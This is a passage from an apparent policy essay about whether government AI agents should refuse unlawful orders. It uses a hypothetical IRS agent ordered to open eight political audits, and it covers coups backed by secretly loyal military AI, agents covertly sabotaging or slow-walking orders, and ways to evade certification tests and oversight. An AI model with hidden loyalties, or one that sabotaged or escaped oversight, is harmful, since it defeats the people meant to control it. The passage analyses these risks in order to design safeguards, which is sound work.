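A middle course is to let the agent refuse openly but do nothing further to stop the order. It would tell the appointee that it won't open the eight audits, explain why, and stay available for other work. It wouldn't pretend to open them, secretly spoil the files, lock the appointee out of the system or resist being retrained. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution takes roughly this approach. It lets Claude act as a conscientious objector but tells it not to use deception or sabotage. For now it also effectively rules out unauthorised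 whistleblowing, because Anthropic doesn't think Claude's judgement is good enough.

An agent that declines an order only withholds its own work, and the appointee can still ask a person to do it. A veto would stop the order altogether, so this difference partly answers the complaint about a veto. Open refusal also partly addresses Swingle's worry about hidden limits, because users can see that the agent has declined, though they may not know what else it would decline.

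But officials who refuse can do more than this. Thomas Tamm, a Justice Department lawyer, was one of the people who told the *New York Times* about President Bush's surveillance programme. James Comey and his colleagues spent two days in 2004 organising resignations. Officials also work slowly on orders they dislike. Livermore counts this as useful friction, but it would be a kind of sabotage if an agent did it secretly. A law-following agent couldn't copy Tamm, because disclosing classified information without permission is usually a crime. Giving a taxpayer's file to a newspaper is usually a crime too.

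The loss is greatest in a coup. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, told Filan in the interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* that he thinks plotters could win if 10% of a country's military AI systems were secretly loyal to them and the other 90% did nothing.

He bases this partly on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers in a coup mostly want to be on the winning side. Plotters therefore try to make everyone believe the coup has already succeeded. They capture a radio station and announce that the senior generals support them, and the claim seems true when nobody contradicts it. They may also gather the commanders in a room, tell them that they have all agreed to the coup, and wait to see if anyone objects.

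An agent in that room would spoil the plotters' claim that everyone agreed if it refused aloud and the commanders could hear it. Quietly doing nothing would help the plotters. The middle course therefore depends heavily on the agent refusing openly, to an audience beyond the person who gave the order.

Letting agents fight back would also be dangerous, because coup plotters could tell them that the other side was staging the coup. Agents trained to defend the constitution by force might then fight for the plotters, while agents that only declined to take part might stay out of it.

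### Laws that nobody can break

Davidson wants AI systems to follow the law but takes the drawbacks seriously. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, suggested that countries can be too stable, since the United States exists because colonists illegally broke away from Britain. Davidson had previously thought that a sensible version of law-following would leave enough room for change, but he conceded that a naive attempt to build one might "lock in too much". He hadn't looked closely at how much good has come from breaking the law.

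Davidson's example is California illegally declaring independence with the support of most of the rest of the country. Today people would settle the matter through some kind of power struggle, and soldiers would have to choose a side. Once AI systems ran the armed forces, their training would have largely decided the matter in advance, whether or not anyone had thought about California. Davidson points out that the question can't be avoided, because even an agent that declined to fight would help whichever side needed it less.

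He suggests telling agents to be wise in a constitutional crisis and to weigh everyone's interests. That might handle California better than following the letter of the law, but it would bring back the democratic objection in full, because the agents would be choosing a country's future using values their developers gave them. He also mentions having agents predict what Supreme Court judges would decide in good faith. The good-faith condition would stop agents from helping judges who had joined a coup.

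Filan also worries that the law is often unclear. He joked that he was only 90% sure the US Air Force is constitutional, because the Constitution mentions an army and a navy but no air force. An agent with the same doubt that refused any order with more than a 10% chance of being unlawful would be close to refusing to work with the Air Force.

### Who bears the risk of error

The two sides may not disagree much about clearly illegal orders. The Pentagon's manual requires soldiers to refuse to fire on the shipwrecked, and the institute objects to vetoes over *lawful* operations; its statement doesn't discuss unlawful ones. The government might still prefer an agent that never refuses and rely on soldiers to catch illegal orders, but that works only while soldiers still carry out the orders.

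The disagreement is over contested orders such as the boat strikes. An agent that helps with a strike has helped to kill people unlawfully if the government's legal theory is wrong. If the theory is right, an agent that refuses has obstructed a policy the elected government was entitled to carry out, and Americans may die as a result. The institute would let accountable officials make the decision and bear the blame for it. O'Keefe and colleagues doubt that blaming officials afterwards is enough, because immunities protect them.

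Neither the government nor the company that trained the agent is accountable to the people who would suffer from its mistakes. The people on the boats can't vote in American elections, and the eight taxpayers have only eight votes. A president in a second term never faces the voters again, though his party does. If soldiers died because an agent wrongly refused to fire, their families couldn't vote out the company that trained it.

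Whether an agent should be able to refuse depends heavily on whether someone else can take over. If an agent wrongly refuses to open an audit, a tax official can open it the next week, so the government loses little by protecting the taxpayer this way. But nobody has time to take over from an agent that refuses to fire at a drone swarm seconds away, so a government has a strong claim to know beforehand that such an agent will fire.

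## What arrangements would give an AI agent's refusal force?

If the AI agent at the IRS refuses to open the eight audits and nothing else happens, the refusal delays the appointee by only a few minutes. A contractor can retrain or replace the model without anyone outside the office finding out. A tax official who refuses can at least turn to a statute against retaliation, an inspector general and the courts. An AI agent's refusal would need its own support, most of which doesn't exist yet.

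### A test that every agent has to pass

O'Keefe and colleagues want the law to keep AI agents out of sensitive government roles until they reach a minimum score on a test of law-following. An appointee who wanted to replace an agent that refused an order with a more compliant one would have to get the replacement through the test too, so switching would no longer be quick.

Congress could back the test by forbidding agencies to spend money on an agent that hasn't passed. It could also make people liable for knowingly using an agent that isn't law-following, as in one rule that O'Keefe and colleagues sketch. That would put some of the risk back on the appointee.

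Software and hardware could also enforce the rule. An agent that passed might receive a digital ID, and the IRS case system could ignore commands from any agent without one. O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest chips that run only certified agents, much as Apple controls which apps an iPhone will install. Chips would be the hardest of these measures to get around, but they would also let whoever issues the certificates shut off every agent in the government. A dishonest executive would badly want to control that power.

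All of this depends on the quality of the test. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson et al., Forethought, 2025) recommends that several independent groups try to make a model break its rules. Auditors with access to the training data and code should also look for secret loyalties. Testers would have to examine the IRS agent's model together with its system prompt and tools, and repeat the test after every change. A full test might need tens of thousands of orders, which is too many to repeat whenever someone edits a sentence in the prompt. A reasonable compromise would be to run a short automatic test for a new prompt and the full test for new weights.

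Test results can also help an executive word an unlawful order so that the agent obeys it, because they show which unlawful orders the agent fails to recognise. Testers could publish the score but show the failed questions only to the developer, who needs them to fix the model.

A tester the executive can't control is hard to find. The president can usually dismiss the head of a body inside the executive branch. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, is safer because only Congress can remove its head. But in 1986 the Supreme Court held that Congress can't assign that official to carry out the law. The GAO could therefore test the IRS agent and publish the score, but it probably couldn't order the IRS to stop using the agent.

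Existing American law mandates some testing but sets no pass mark for refusal. The annual defence act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to develop a standard method for assessing its AI models. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) point out in *The NDAA* that Congress set no minimum performance. The method isn't due until June 2027, and the Pentagon has until January 2028 to assess its major systems. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, so a targeting agent used by thirty officers wouldn't qualify.

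The same act requires intelligence agencies to evaluate their AI for "lawfulness", among other qualities. Toh (2025), in *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions*, welcomes this as a sign that Congress also sees such AI as its responsibility, but calls the framework "threadbare". An agency might meet the requirement by checking that its own use of a model is legal, without testing whether the model would refuse an illegal order.

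Civilian agencies such as the IRS follow M-25-21, a 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office. It requires testing before use, human oversight and a way for people to appeal for high-impact AI. An agency's own chief AI officer can waive these requirements, and none of them obliges an AI agent to refuse anything.

The EU AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to assess the risks of "reasonably foreseeable misuse" once its rules for those systems apply. An official's unlawful order could count as misuse, but the act doesn't require a system to refuse it, and it exempts military and national security uses.

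### Two keys to the agent

Certifying an agent achieves little if someone can change it afterward. Forethought recommends dividing a model's development among teams and having several people review the code. It also suggests requiring more than one person's permission to use versions without safeguards. The US military applies a similar rule to nuclear weapons, which nobody may handle alone. Under such a rule, the IRS could propose a new system prompt, but a second office would have to approve it before the agent received it.

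A digital fingerprint would show whether anyone had skipped that step. To make one, a computer reduces the model's weights to a short string of characters, and changing even one weight produces a different string. Inspectors could compare the original string with one computed from the agent now running. They would need another fingerprint for the system prompt, because changing the prompt doesn't change the weights. Neither fingerprint would reveal that the appointee had given the eight names to a different model, so the case system also has to check IDs.

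Two offices with the same boss offer little more protection than one. If the IRS commissioner can dismiss the people who run both, the appointee needs to persuade only the commissioner. For military AI, Forethought suggests sending orders through several officials or requiring several senior officers to approve them, and possibly giving judges a veto.

Forethought also wants militaries to buy AI from several companies, so that if one company plants a secret loyalty in its models, those models don't control everything. But this can weaken ordinary refusal, because when one model refuses an order, an executive can try another supplier's. Buying from several companies is therefore safer if every model has to pass the same test.

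These controls also slow lawful changes. If the agent starts refusing to open any audits, the IRS will want to fix it the same day. Forethought acknowledges that safeguards which reduce productivity are easier for a leader to remove, since the leader can point to real delays. An emergency procedure could let the agency switch the agent off at once but still require both approvals to make it more obedient.

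### Sending the refusal to someone else

In *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) note that employees exposed the My Lai massacre and the abuses at Abu Ghraib, whereas AI agents will by default protect the government's secrets. They ask whether an agent could instead report to Congress automatically or answer congressional subpoenas. Forethought makes a similar proposal for requests to help with a coup.

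The logging system could send these reports, so the agent wouldn't have to decide whether to leak anything. Congress would have authorised the reports in advance, so they wouldn't be the unauthorised whistleblowing that Anthropic effectively rules out for Claude. Section 7217 already requires IRS employees to report White House requests for audits. Congress could extend it to make the IRS forward any such request that reaches an agent, whether or not the agent refuses.

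Tax returns are confidential, so a report to Congress would have to leave out the eight names or go only to the tax committees, which can already obtain returns. The problem is worse for classified orders, because few people are allowed to read them.

An inspector general could also receive too many reports. The cautious IRS agent, which refuses 19 unlawful orders and 200 lawful ones a year, would produce 219 reports, or about four a week. One office could probably read them all, but if it could investigate only 50, chosen at random, it would find about four of the 19 unlawful orders on average. A thousand such agents would produce 219,000 reports a year.

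Sorting the reports would make it easier to notice an appointee who kept repeating a refused order, so each new attempt would carry a risk.

Reviewers who saw only reports of refusals would miss every unlawful order that the agent carried out. Forethought recommends logging everything and reviewing it afterwards, partly because some misuse becomes visible only over many sessions. A reviewer with the full log could also connect the pieces of an order that an appointee had split among several people.

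The executive can also act against whoever receives the reports. In September 2025 a federal judge ruled that President Trump's mass dismissal of inspectors general that January had broken the law, which required him to give Congress notice and reasons. But she didn't reinstate them, partly because he could then give notice and dismiss them again 30 days later.

It is therefore safer to send each report to several recipients who don't owe their jobs to the same person. Suppose an inspector general, a congressional committee and a court would each independently act on a true report half the time. The chance that at least one acts is 1 − 0.5³, or about 88%. That chance falls to 75% if the executive controls the inspector general, and to 50% if the president's party also controls the committee and ignores the report. Adding a fourth recipient whom the president can dismiss would barely raise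 it.

Forethought proposes sharing such information with legislators from all the major parties. The eight audits would then reach members who wanted to act, though a minority party might be able to do little more than write letters, as in the Adams case.

Congress already requires an automatic report when the Pentagon waives its policy on autonomous weapons. The Pentagon has to tell the defence committees within 30 days and give unclassified reasons. A House Armed Services Committee draft of the 2027 defence bill includes a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. Such a programme would help only if it covered refusals, and even then staff might report them as faults to fix.

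Congress also has ways to punish officials who don't report. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, notes that the Senate's version restricts officials' travel until they meet certain objectives. Agency heads would probably pay more attention to the reports if they couldn't travel until the reports arrived.

### A person who has to decide

When the agent refuses an order, it could send the order and its reasons to a named official. The agent couldn't veto the order, but an official would again be able to refuse it. The named tax official could decline to open the eight audits, and if they opened them, they couldn't later claim they hadn't been warned.

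The appointee shouldn't be able to choose this official. A loyal appointee would sign at once, and an employee in Schedule Policy/Career would have no statutory protection for refusing. A career official with full protection would be better, especially if the agency rotated the job so that nobody could prepare the right person in advance.

Habit could weaken the arrangement. An official who is right to override the cautious agent 91% of the time may stop reading its reasons.

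Commanders in combat have to be able to act immediately, so one facing a drone swarm could override the agent's refusal on the spot and explain afterwards. An official opening a tax audit should not need that power.

In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose a broader system in which an independent registry ties every AI agent to an identified legal person. Software would check each agent's actions against the relevant law as the agent works. Someone could also revoke the agent's authority, and whoever held that power would become another target for a dishonest executive.

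The House draft of the 2027 defence bill applies the idea of a named official to the military. According to Basumallik and colleagues, it would require the Pentagon to have procedures for identifying who authorises, supervises and ends the use of force by AI systems. The Senate draft regulates autonomous weapons in more detail. According to PolicyRisk, a website that summarises bills, it would require rules on testing and human oversight before the military deploys AI in weapons. As summarised, neither draft would make the weapon itself refuse an unlawful order.

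The final bill may look quite different. On 22 October, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include strong safeguards (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*).

### Help for the people harmed

If the audits go ahead anyway, the eight taxpayers need a way to undo them. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that Congress create a right to sue the federal government for harm done by an agent that isn't law-following, and remove the immunities that normally block such suits. Because any damages would come from public money, they would do little to deter the appointee.

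Cancelling the unlawful act would probably deter more. Courts can already "set aside" many unlawful agency decisions, and O'Keefe and colleagues would apply the same principle to directives from AI henchmen. If a court cancelled the audits and any penalties, the appointee would gain much less from finding a model that would open them.

The taxpayers would first have to find out what happened. An audit notice doesn't show who chose them for audit, so somebody would have to tell them about the refusal once an investigation was over. A tax law that generally bars suits to stop the assessment or collection of a tax might then block their suit, and Congress would need to write an exception for this case.

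Courts are also slow. Blycha and colleagues cite Australia's Robodebt scheme, in which the government used automated calculations to demand welfare repayments. The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people. Court cases ended the practice only after several years, but an agent could send demands to that many people in a day.

O'Keefe and colleagues ask in their research agenda whether government agents could comply with court orders automatically. If they did, one judge could stop all the audits at once, without waiting for the IRS to tell its staff, which is another reason to give such cases to a panel of judges.

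### Rules that would weaken refusal

The Trump administration's main policy on AI in defence and intelligence is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which the president signed on 5 June. Parts of it would suit a law-following agent. It requires AI systems to operate "in accordance with applicable laws", bars agencies from using them for unlawful surveillance, and defines the chain of command as serving "a lawful objective".

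But the memorandum lists government policies and guidance alongside the law without saying which takes priority, and nobody can enforce it in court. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* concludes that the memorandum settles who controls an AI system after deployment, but leaves open whether the developer, the executive, the courts or Congress decides what is lawful.

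Other parts could remove refusals. AI systems must be "steerable", meaning that people can shape their internal behaviour towards chosen objectives. Agencies must also ensure that no company can prevent the use of a system the military depends on, disable it, or change it substantially without the government's approval. On a narrow reading, this requirement forbids a remote off switch but doesn't affect a refusal that the developer trained into the model before delivery. A broader reading would also cover trained refusals, because they let the developer prevent the military from using the system in some ways. The D.C. Circuit's interpretation of "manipulate" in the Anthropic case makes the broad reading easier to defend.

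The memorandum gives developers another reason to train their models to refuse less. It tells agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year.

A company needs the government's approval to change a deployed model substantially, but the government doesn't need approval from anyone outside the executive to change it. *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (Castro, 2026) describes the Pentagon's position as being that the government is responsible for obeying the law, and suppliers don't need to build that into their code. This position leaves little room for requiring outside approval.

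NSPM-11 also replaced a 2024 memorandum by President Biden. According to Toh, the earlier guidance had called for whistleblower channels and evaluations by an independent reviewing authority, though agencies could waive its safeguards. President Trump ordered a new policy within 90 days and asked the defence secretary and the intelligence chiefs, who all work for him, to write standard testing methods.

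### The eight audits under two sets of inspectors

Suppose Congress has enacted all the safeguards. The IRS agent has passed its test, the case system checks IDs, and a record of every refusal goes to the Treasury's inspector general, the tax committees and a sealed court file. The appointee then enters the eight names. In one version of this case, the inspector general and the testing body are independent. In the other, the executive controls both.

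| Step | Independent inspector general and testing body | Executive controls both |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gets the order | It refuses, and the log keeps the appointee's exact words | The same |
| The reports go out | The inspector general opens an investigation | The inspector general closes the file, but the committees and the court still have copies |
| A career official gets the order | The official declines and can ask the inspector general for help | The official may still decline, but expects no help from the inspector general |
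| The appointee asks for a "corrected" agent | The new version opens political audits in testing, so it fails | The testing body calls the first refusal a malfunction and certifies the new version |
| The new agent tries to open the audits | The case system rejects it because it has no valid ID | The case system accepts it |
| The eight taxpayers | They never receive a notice | They receive notices and have to go to court |
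| The appointee | Faces questions from the inspector general | Faces questions only if a committee or a judge acts |

The testing body matters more than the inspector general. If the executive controls only the inspector general, the agent still refuses, its replacement still fails the test, and other people still get the reports. But if the executive controls only the testing body, it can install an agent that opens the audits without objecting, so an honest inspector general never receives a report of a refusal.

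In the second column, the first refusal at least left copies with Congress and the court. A more careful executive would have the obedient version certified before anyone typed the eight names, so there would be no refusal to report. The best protection is to log every order, including those the agent carries out, and keep a copy outside the executive's control. The GAO could check a random sample of the log, but it could easily miss eight audits among many thousands unless it looked specifically for requests from political appointees.

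Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of its safeguards while seizing power, but still expects them to help, because no leader could remove all of them alone and some would never try to seize power without an easy opportunity. To control the testing body, the executive in the second column would have to replace or pressure the people who run the tests. Those people could refuse to certify the new agent, or resign and explain why.
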